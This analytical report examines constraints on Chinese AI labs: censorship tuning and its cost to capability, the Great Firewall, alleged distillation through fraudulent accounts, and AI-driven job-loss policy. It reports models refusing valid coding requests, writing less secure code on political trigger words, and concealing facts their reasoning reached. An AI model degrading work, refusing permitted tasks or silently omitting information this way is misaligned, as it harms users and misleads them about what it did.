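An "alignment tax" is any ability that a model loses when developers train it to behave in a certain way. The argument that political tuning has this effect begins with a model that has learned from its data what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for denying this or changing the subject. Training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it could learn a broader habit than the company intended, such as saying what is expected or stopping its reasoning when a subject looks risky. A model that did this in science or programming would be less useful for building AGI.

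Naseh and colleagues tested part of this argument. They fine-tuned a small Alibaba model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked examples plus between 0 and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 added, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 41.9% for the version trained without censored answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 20% compared with 16.7%, a difference of one problem in 30.

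On a third test, MATH 500, all six censored models scored two to five percentage points below the uncensored version's 84.6%. But the model with 30 censored answers did slightly better than the model with one, which we wouldn't expect if censorship were causing the drop. The researchers conclude that performance was largely unaffected.

The experiment did reveal side effects. Adding more censored answers made the model censor other Chinese subjects more and skip its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its answers weren't necessarily wrong, but reasoning models owe much of their strength to those intermediate steps, and skipping them could seriously hurt performance on harder problems. The experiment covered one political subject and a small model, while a company preparing for registration has to cover 31 kinds of risk.

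The experiment also shows that censorship takes little training to instil. After training on just ten examples, the model censored 82% of the Taiwan questions, and the researchers needed only four Nvidia A100 chips. Teaching a model which political questions it must still answer is surely harder, but it is unlikely to use up computing power that a laboratory needs for its next model.

### What happened when Perplexity removed the censorship

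In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that sells an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had commercial reasons for this. eWeek quotes the company as saying it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a user asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price, a question a financial analyst would need answered.

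Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts about them. In its documentation for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, the company says the model answers questions on these topics accurately and has kept its high reasoning ability.

If censorship had been suppressing R1's reasoning in general, removing it should have made the model better at mathematics, but Perplexity claims only that the model got no worse. This is evidence against a large alignment tax. It isn't decisive, because Perplexity was checking its own product for damage, and retraining with political questions might not restore an ability that DeepSeek's earlier tuning had weakened.

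Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their censored questions with answers from the original R1, after finding a way to make R1 reason about the questions first. Two OpenAI models, used as judges, rated the original more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of the comparisons. One of R1 1776's answers, for example, falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. The researchers were comparing Perplexity's method with their own, so they had a stake in the outcome, and AI judges make mistakes. But the result suggests that DeepSeek's tuning had hidden much of the information R1 had learned without erasing it.

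### Sensitive words and insecure code

The best evidence that political tuning harms a model more widely comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. It gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and added various phrases to the instructions, some of them politically sensitive in China and irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

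CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 produced code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no political trigger phrases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of eight percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. The figure in the headline of VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* is also a relative increase. R1 refused 45% of programming requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even when it had already planned a valid answer in its reasoning.

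CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. Cybersecurity Help explains in *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* that R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something negative, which may then have affected the code it writes. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without political tuning.

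CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from attention to the problem, but its own figures suggest the problem is limited. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives flaw rates of 16% for a large Western reasoning model and 51% for a smaller Western model. R1 was safer than the smaller model even when the request mentioned Tibet, and without a sensitive phrase its code was nearly as secure as the large model's. A defect that appears when a request contains certain words is serious for a programmer working on a Tibetan project, but it would hardly slow a laboratory that uses the model to develop its successor.

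### Capability and censorship in later models

CAISI tested two DeepSeek models, the original R1 and the later R1-0528, and found the later one more censored. R1-0528 nevertheless scored higher on seven of the eight capability tests in NIST's results. Its score rose from 25% to 45% on a set of real software problems and from 73% to 81% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek improved the model in other ways at the same time, so R1-0528 might have done better still without the political tuning, but heavy tuning didn't prevent quick progress. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, an early assessment, similarly found that censorship restricted what Chinese chatbots could say without ruining their answers to other questions.

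In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The results below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
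| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own report was more flattering and put V4 about level with American models only two months older. CAISI's estimate is more convincing, despite its interest in the outcome, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

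V4 trailed the American models most on abstract puzzles, long programming tasks and hacking, none of which has any obvious political content. Political tuning could be responsible only if it had damaged the model's general reasoning. V4's mathematics scores show no sign of that, but they are so close to 100% that a real difference might not show up in them. A shortage of computing power would explain the weaker results at least as well. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also made a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, though NIST notes that they based their estimate of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

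A comparison of two large models trained identically except for political tuning would settle whether the tuning makes a model less capable, but nobody has published one. A Chinese laboratory could make the comparison, since it would have a version of its model from before the tuning. For now, a loss of a few percentage points is possible, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that censorship is what keeps Chinese models behind.

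Officials haven't relaxed the requirement for the sake of better models. The CAC's 2025 campaign, which began three months after R1 made DeepSeek a national success, made companies strengthen their political filters. If political tuning weakens models as little as these tests suggest, the leadership has had no reason to choose between censorship and capability.

### Longer reasoning, agents and foreign users

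Political tuning could become a greater burden as models reason for longer. R1 usually skipped its reasoning when asked about a forbidden subject, which works for a single question. QwQ-32B sometimes reasoned about the subject anyway. When Naseh and colleagues asked it about Tiananmen Square, its reasoning covered the protests, the declaration of martial law and the deaths, but its answer was that it couldn't give a summary. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reach a forbidden fact, and the company must then hide the reasoning, cut it short or train the model to avoid the fact in its reasoning too.

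AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own, raise a similar difficulty. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a document about Taiwanese independence leaves one question unanswered. But if an agent studying a company's suppliers comes across such a document and stops there, or leaves it out without saying so, it may spoil the whole study. The tests so far mostly involve single questions and short programming tasks, so it isn't known how often this would happen.

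The effect on trust abroad is also unclear. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may unknowingly pass on the censorship. Pan and Xu mention that GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, raised this concern. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

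Such stories haven't stopped developers from using the models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Kimi K2 Thinking censored little in English, yet in its first month it had only a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had in its first month. Developers evidently care more about other things. But downloads are free, and a bank or foreign ministry that wants to rely on a model for years may judge it differently. If such customers stay away, Chinese laboratories will have less money for their next training runs, but nobody has yet measured how many stay away because of the censorship.

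## The Great Firewall and Chinese labs' access to data, models and tools

The Great Firewall is the technical and legal system China uses to block or filter foreign websites and services. Its purpose is to control what the public can read, but it also restricts some sites that AI developers rely on for data, models and software. In 2023 China blocked Hugging Face, an American website where developers share all three. The block made work harder for individual programmers, but well-funded laboratories kept most of their access to foreign models and data, partly through connections the government permits and, American companies allege, partly through fraud.

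### What Hugging Face offers a laboratory

AI developers rarely build everything themselves. A team that wants a model to answer medical questions might download an open-weights model, medical questions to train it on and a standard test to measure the result, then publish its own version for others to improve. Hugging Face hosts all of these. Much AI software also downloads files from the site automatically and can stop working when the site is inaccessible.

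Hugging Face hosted more than 365,000 models by October 2023, according to *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023). A frontier laboratory needs almost none of them because it trains its own main model. It is more likely to use the site to study rivals' open models, collect datasets and publish its releases.

### How China blocked the site

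Rest of World (2024) dates the block on Hugging Face to 7 May 2023, citing GFWeb, a system academic researchers built to track the Firewall. The next day, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, complained of losing access. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development*, a ChinaTalk article by an anonymous contributor, L-Squared, reports that service soon resumed but had failed again by 12 September. Hugging Face told Matsakis on 20 October that it could do little about government regulations.

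The reason for the block isn't clear. L-Squared and Matsakis suspect it was the Interim Measures on generative AI, since Hugging Face let people use models not registered with the CAC. This explanation fits the September block better than the one in May, when the rules were still a draft. L-Squared suggests that officials may also have wanted to push developers toward Chinese platforms. Hugging Face had been active in China. It opened a WeChat account in November 2022 and a Chinese-language blog the following April, and its head for China spoke at a government-sponsored conference in Shanghai in July 2023.

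A Beijing engineer who wrote on Zhihu as Johnson7788 spent almost a month trying to get access to the site restored. He called and emailed several government bodies, and told the national centre for cybersecurity emergencies that training models had become almost impossible. Each office referred him elsewhere. L-Squared concludes that the authorities put control of information ahead of a flourishing AI industry. Johnson's experience doesn't quite prove that, because nobody he reached would admit to having made a decision, let alone to having considered its effect on the industry.

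Officials have been more lenient with GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. China has blocked it several times, including for a few days in October 2023, but has always restored access. L-Squared attributes this to GitHub's importance to Chinese programmers, which the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee pointed out publicly when censors blocked the site in 2013. By contrast, Voidly (2026), a small project that measures internet censorship, found that China was still blocking Hugging Face in June 2026. By late November, Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* gave no result because the project had paused its checks.

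### ModelScope, mirrors and approved connections

The main Chinese alternative to Hugging Face is ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in November 2022. By the end of July 2023 it had two million developers and 45 million downloads, but only a little over 1,000 models. Baidu runs a similar site, AI Studio. L-Squared found that Chinese companies were reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site, which left gaps in both collections. AI Studio also required contributors to use Baidu's own framework instead of PyTorch, the one most developers know. Gitee, the Chinese counterpart to GitHub, had more than 10 million users, but a search there for Meta's Llama models produced about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face.

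Some of these gaps were easy to fill, because anyone may copy an open model or dataset to a server inside China, creating a "mirror". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute, offers one large dataset on its own site, on ModelScope and on Hugging Face, according to its *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*. Chinese developers can therefore get the files without crossing the Firewall, and foreigners can still get them from Hugging Face, which China blocks.

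Companies can also cross the Firewall legally. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another computer, which hides its destination from the censors. China bans most VPNs but licenses some for businesses. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, write that the government tolerates these to avoid crippling the economy, but can still see which sites people visit. L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to keep using Hugging Face this way. A laboratory that only wants to download a dataset has little reason to mind officials seeing this.

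Some observers, such as Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, expected much more damage. After the block, Xu argued that China might stay permanently behind the United States in generative AI, and he began his case with Hugging Face. But in mid-2024, less than a year after the September block, Alibaba's Qwen2 led Hugging Face's own ranking of open language models, ahead of Meta's Llama 3, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. China has remained behind, so Xu's forecast hasn't been disproved, but it is hard to blame the lag on the block when Chinese laboratories were doing so well on the site.

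### How little of the training data is Chinese

There is less open Chinese text for training language models than the number of Chinese speakers would suggest. Censors delete some of it, and people leave other things unwritten because they know the censors are there. China also blocks Wikipedia and other foreign sites where its citizens might have written at length. Much of what they do write is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside companies can't easily collect it. This probably hinders Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, less than it hinders a laboratory like Moonshot.

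One Chinese estimate is that only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets is Chinese. Chinese developers can choose a richer mixture, but they too rely mostly on English. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset that BAAI, a Beijing institute, offers on the three sites and designed for training models in both languages. It takes up about 35 terabytes, of which 22.5 terabytes are English web pages and 5.2 terabytes, or about 15% of the total, are Chinese ones. The rest includes mathematics, scientific papers and computer code. The English web pages come from Nemotron-CC, a dataset prepared by the American chip company Nvidia.

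English text makes up for most of the shortage, because a model that learns physics or programming in one language can largely use it in another. But a model can't learn much from English text about Chinese contract law or the dialects of Sichuan. Such knowledge matters much more for selling a chatbot in China than for building AGI.

Censorship also skews the Chinese text that remains. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* searched the Chinese documents in the open dataset CulturaX for five-word sequences that also appear in state-media articles or in texts from the Party's study app. It used CulturaX because companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much official language a model such as Qwen or Kimi has learned from. The skew should be worst on politics, where companies have to tune their models' answers anyway.

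The party-state doesn't object to text just because it is foreign. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the draft standard for chatbots, shows that regulators wanted companies to include more foreign-language material. L-Squared thought the draft's ban on training with blocked information would rule out the datasets on Hugging Face, but regulators dropped the ban from the 2025 standard.

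### The officially vetted corpora

The government has also tried to supply approved Chinese text. On 20 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*, a committee of the Cybersecurity Association of China announced a first batch of training data for large models. The association works under the CAC's guidance. The association released version 4.0 of its Chinese Internet Basic Corpus on 15 September 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). Baidu, Zhihu, the speech-technology company iFlytek and the national cybersecurity emergency centre helped prepare it. Developers must register and verify their identity before downloading it.

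Version 4.0 contains 120 gigabytes of data, about a fortieth of the Chinese web text in BAAI's collection and less than half a percent of the whole collection. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, so the corpus holds at most about 40 billion characters. Toolnavs' *Chinese Internet corpus resource platform open source data*, a directory entry and not a strong source, lists the basic part of version 2.0 at the same size, with about 38 million items, and the wider platform at 2.7 terabytes in 27 datasets. The association describes the text as checked and trustworthy, which presumably also means politically acceptable.

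At 120 gigabytes, the corpus is too small to train a competitive frontier model on its own. It may be modestly useful to a small company that wants clean Chinese text and an easier registration, or to a larger one near the end of training, when a little good data can have a large effect. Companies remain free to use other data, so the corpus would become a serious constraint only if regulators required them to train on approved text alone.

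The emergency centre and several partners released two other datasets on the same day, according to a People's Daily report carried by 网易, *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026). One contains 100,000 texts and 100,000 images for research on detecting AI-generated content. The other is meant to make models better at cybersecurity and includes material on hacking attacks, network alerts and software vulnerabilities. The centre also helped prepare the vetted corpus, so it is both supplying approved text and trying to make models more capable.

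### American companies' bans on Chinese users

Foreign companies impose some of the restrictions themselves. OpenAI chose not to open ChatGPT to China, and in 2023 it refused even Hong Kong phone numbers, as TIME reported. Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, and many start-ups relied on them, until the company closed that too in July 2024. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, neither the American nor the Chinese government had forced it to. Anthropic, which makes Claude, excludes China and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, the former for what it calls national security reasons.

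China's blocks and foreign companies' own bans sometimes overlap. When Voidly tested connections in April 2026, China was blocking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini outright, but not Claude's website. OpenAI also turns Chinese users away, so the Party's block on ChatGPT does laboratories very little further harm as long as OpenAI's ban stands. Hugging Face, by contrast, wants Chinese users, and only the Firewall keeps them out. The laboratories' loss of Hugging Face is therefore a result of the Party's policy, unlike their loss of Claude.

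### What the distillation dispute shows about access

American companies say that Chinese laboratories have been using their models despite restrictions on access. They object to distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also use distillation to replace scarce human text with synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

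Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three labs had allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell American models and replace banned accounts with new ones. In June, Anthropic told two American senators that operators connected with Alibaba had run another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. A later report, described in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), named seven laboratories and gave much larger numbers.

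| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in the later report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | over 3.4 million, June and July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named again |

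Anthropic says that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning and used the results to train three versions of Qwen. Alibaba's staff also allegedly used Claude to build their training systems and help with research on model design. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model for some of the political tuning that Chinese rules require.

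Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the companies it accuses, supports American export controls and has asked Congress to penalise the laboratories. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their song lyrics, which it defends as fair use. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the laboratories using technical records that outsiders can't inspect. The totals may also overstate the amount of training data, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are said to have passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and some of the exchanges may have been used only to answer those customers.

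On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency and other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI industry depends on the practice. OpenAI had told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, as Just Security recounts.

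The Chinese replies mostly defend distillation without addressing the accounts. Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the technique is common throughout the industry. SenseTime is one of the seven laboratories Anthropic later named. Chen and Zhang (2026) also report, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. An American official said that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

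That account of the talks comes from a Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The investigation also contains better evidence than Anthropic's totals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, which show companies and universities using OpenAI's models and other American tools to produce training data, and Beijing encouraging distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories. This evidence comes mostly from the users' own descriptions of their work, so it doesn't depend on an American company's ability to identify its customers.

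Chinese developers can still reach the strongest foreign models despite the Firewall and the American bans. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. It also leaves a laboratory dependent on a supplier that is trying to shut it out. But that risk comes from American AI companies and the US government, and the Party has done nothing visible to discourage the practice.

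### Who bears the cost

Someone learning AI at home is in a much weaker position than an Alibaba engineer. The best estimate of VPN use comes from Batke and Edelson, who studied leaked traffic records from Xinjiang for January to July 2023. They conclude that probably only a few percent of Chinese internet users have a VPN of any kind, although earlier estimates ran as high as 30%. Repression makes Xinjiang unusual, but they think the national figure would be in single digits even if people elsewhere used VPNs two or three times as much as people there.

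Many of the foreign connections in those records probably didn't work. About 48,000 people in Xinjiang reached Google on an average day, but each exchanged only 1.7 megabytes of data, less than it takes to load many web pages. A model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, usually takes up about 14 gigabytes, which is too much to download through a connection that only briefly gets past the censors.

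Unlicensed VPNs are also risky. The authorities confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who used one, according to L-Squared, who thought the case would frighten others. The human rights organisation HRIC (2026) reports that many VPN services are shutting down, and that the approved ones are closely monitored and block many foreign sites. Researchers who use an approved VPN may therefore not always be able to reach what they need. It is unknown how often this happens to AI researchers, because the only evidence is traffic records for the general public and a few personal accounts like Johnson's.

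It is still fairly clear that money reduces the damage. A large laboratory can pay for a licensed connection, keep its own copies of models and datasets, and assign engineers when something stops working. A university may have the connection but not the spare engineers. A new start-up may have neither, and the end of OpenAI's service in 2024 probably hurt such companies more than it hurt Alibaba, which had its own models. Start-ups vary widely, however. Moonshot and Zhipu are start-ups too, and if Anthropic is right, they ran millions of exchanges with Claude.

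The Firewall looks like a nuisance for China's frontier AI companies rather than a binding constraint. The party-state has avoided choosing between censorship and AI by letting useful institutions bypass the Firewall while keeping it in place for everyone else. The larger loss may be students who would have become good researchers if they had been able to download a model and experiment with it. That loss would take years to show up and would be very hard to trace to a website blocked in 2023.

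## Robotaxis, dismissals and the fear of mass unemployment

Censorship seems to hinder Chinese laboratories fairly little, but unemployment could be a more serious obstacle. AGI could replace most people who do intellectual work, and the Party sees mass unemployment as a threat to stability. Officials have slowed the spread of robotaxis, and courts have made it more expensive for companies to replace workers with AI. But the government is also pressing companies to use far more AI, and there is no sign that it has limited the training of any model to protect jobs.

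### Why jobs are a political matter

The Party doesn't face competitive elections, and its leaders rely heavily on rising living standards for public support. People who lose their jobs may protest, and officials worry that protests will spread. In the State Council's *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), the employment plan for 2026 to 2030, the government ties employment to the country's lasting stability and makes avoiding large-scale unemployment its bottom line. It also promises a job for at least one person in every household where nobody works. Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) describes the change in title, from "employment promotion" in earlier plans to "employment-first" in this one, as an upgrade.

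Young people have the most trouble finding work. In August 2026, 18.9% of the urban labour force aged 16 to 24, not counting students, was unemployed. The rate fell to 18% in September, still slightly higher than a year earlier (UDN, *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高*, 2026), and to 17.2% in October (UDN, *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%*, 2026). Among people aged 30 to 59, it was 3.9%. Chinese universities expected a record 12.7 million graduates in 2026, 480,000 more than the year before (China Daily, 2026).

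The government is sensitive about these numbers. Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) reports that the statistics bureau stopped publishing unemployment by age group after the youth rate reached a record 21.3% in mid-2023. That December, the bureau adopted a new method that excludes students. The August 2026 rate equals the highest recorded with this method.

AI may have little to do with the current unemployment rate. The economy is sluggish, and the State Council mainly blames a mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs. But companies are adopting AI while millions of graduates already can't find suitable work, so officials have little room for error.

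### The Wuhan robotaxis

By mid-2024, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had several hundred driverless cars in Wuhan, a large city in central China. Residents protested that the cars would put taxi drivers out of work, and a local taxi company petitioned the transport authorities to restrict them. According to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times in April 2026, regulators froze approvals for new robotaxis in late 2024 to calm the public and began issuing permits again in early 2025.

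Regulators stopped issuing licences again in 2026, this time over safety. On 31 March more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. The police thought a system fault was the likely cause. In April the industry ministry and two other agencies summoned officials from cities with self-driving cars and told them to review their safety monitoring. Bloomberg's sources said regulators had also suspended new licences across the country, so companies couldn't add cars, start test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu had to stop its service in Wuhan during the investigation, but its competitors Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere.

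Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the suspension (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). But *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) also describes a suspension of several months, which had ended by 23 July.

Only the freeze that began in 2024 can clearly be attributed to fear of unemployment. Bloomberg also mentions public anger about job losses as a concern in 2026, but a hundred cars stuck in traffic would have alarmed regulators even without complaints from taxi drivers. Both times, officials held the industry back for some months and then let it continue.

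The pauses may have slowed progress in self-driving. Driving systems improve partly by meeting unusual situations on real roads, and a company that can't add cars or start tests meets fewer of them. But these systems are specialised, and a shortage of Wuhan traffic data wouldn't stop Baidu from training its ERNIE language models. Baidu might have had a little less money to spend on those models, though Apollo Go had only hundreds of cars nationwide in 2026. Investors may also have become more cautious. When Bloomberg published its report, Pony AI's shares had fallen by about 30% that year and WeRide's by almost 10%, but both companies were also losing money, so it is hard to say how much of the fall regulators caused.

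### Two workers replaced by AI

Labour tribunals have also ruled on individual dismissals linked to AI. In Beijing, a technology company dismissed a map data collector after switching to AI for the work. He took the case to arbitration, which in China normally comes before a labour lawsuit, and won. The panel found that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not treat that decision as an event beyond its control and shift the consequences onto the employee. Beijing's labour bureau published the decision on 26 December 2025 in a collection of "typical" cases.

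The better-known case comes from Hangzhou, a centre of the AI industry in eastern China. People's Daily's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that a man named Zhou joined an AI company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked the answers of language models and filtered out illegal content and private information. When models took over this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, a cut of 40%. He refused, and the company ended his contract, citing reorganisation and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan, slightly more than a year's pay.

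Zhou asked for more and won in arbitration. The company sued in August 2025, lost in a district court and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published its decision on 28 April 2026.

The court applied a provision of the Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. It held that this normally means an event such as a merger or the relocation of the company, and that replacing a worker with AI didn't qualify. It also found that the company hadn't shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and that a job with such a large pay cut wasn't a reasonable alternative. The court added, in its own account of the case quoted in KIOS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026), that the company had not cited downsizing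 or operating difficulties.

Neither decision binds courts elsewhere. Unlike judges in England or the United States, Chinese judges don't have to follow earlier rulings, although they must take account of "guiding cases" chosen by the Supreme People's Court. The "typical" cases that local courts and labour bureaus publish have less authority and mainly show employers and other tribunals how the authorities would like such disputes to end. Another court could side with a company that offered a comparable job or was in real financial trouble. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, reports growing calls for a comprehensive legal framework for AI, and the State Council said in May that it was working on one.

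The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case just before International Workers' Day, as one example of protecting the rights of "AI enterprises and workers". The wording fits the outcome, because the company only had to pay more for the dismissal. Neither decision stops an employer from using AI to do the work.

Employers can also automate without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire or by hiring fewer graduates. Stronger protection for people like Zhou could therefore hurt young people, who already have the highest unemployment rate.

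Higher compensation might slightly reduce demand for AI, and so the income of the companies that develop it. But Zhou's case suggests that automation can also help these companies. Chinese rules on chatbots require a lot of the kind of checking and filtering he did, and if models can do part of it, companies will need fewer people to comply.

### Official targets for using more AI

While tribunals were deciding these cases, the government was telling companies to adopt AI faster. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the founding document of AI Plus, called for the penetration rate of AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These devices presumably include phones and computers with built-in AI. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public services,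 government and international cooperation.

These targets measure how widely people use the technology, so 90% penetration doesn't mean that AI will do 90% of the work. A phone with an AI assistant could count toward the targets without anyone losing a job. But agents probably couldn't spread this far through industry and government without taking over many office tasks. The State Council expects AI Plus to create new jobs as well. In the same document, it called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* (2026).

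The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 introduced an "employment-friendly" model of development. According to China Daily, an action plan that soon followed requires officials to assess how major projects and policies will affect employment. It also requires state-owned enterprises to increase their recruitment of new graduates by more than five percentage points. These enterprises can hire some of the people private companies don't, which makes it easier for the government to let private companies automate.

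The labour ministry had already announced on 27 January 2026 that it would issue a separate document on AI, as People's Daily's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reports. Commenting on the announcement in *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?* (2026), Qiu told readers of the state-run Huanqiu website not to think of AI as a monster. He argued that steam engines and assembly lines had created more jobs than they destroyed, and that Chinese cities had added 12.67 million jobs in 2025, though he conceded that AI might take over standardised and entry-level work.

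### The employment guidelines of October 2026

The State Council's General Office issued a document on 16 October 2026 and published it a week later, according to UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. It sets out 18 tasks in six areas. It was probably the document the ministry had promised, though it came from a higher level of government.

Some of these concern where companies should use AI, with priority given to dangerous work and jobs they can't fill. In labour-intensive industries, officials are to be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of adoption, to reduce the harm to workers. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, explains that projects will also need an employment-risk assessment if they could affect many jobs and are in a field subject to market-access requirements. Robotaxis, which need licences, seem to be an obvious example.

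The General Office also encourages, but does not require, companies that introduce AI on a large scale to set up an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn employees early and help them retrain or find other work. It gives local governments more definite duties, such as preparing for job losses from AI as part of their existing system for preventing mass unemployment.

The guidelines also give AI companies some help. ITHome's *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应* quotes the General Office telling government investment funds, including the national AI industry fund, to support AI firms on market terms. The office also wants high-quality open-source AI communities, which it hopes will lead to new businesses that hire people.

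Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks the guidelines are a major change. In *قواعد جديدة تهدف إلى جعل نمو الذكاء الاصطناعي داعما لفرص العمل*, Sada El-Balad's summary of a China Daily report, she says that the government used to let technology advance and leave the labour market to adapt, but is now building employment goals into AI's development, from research to application.

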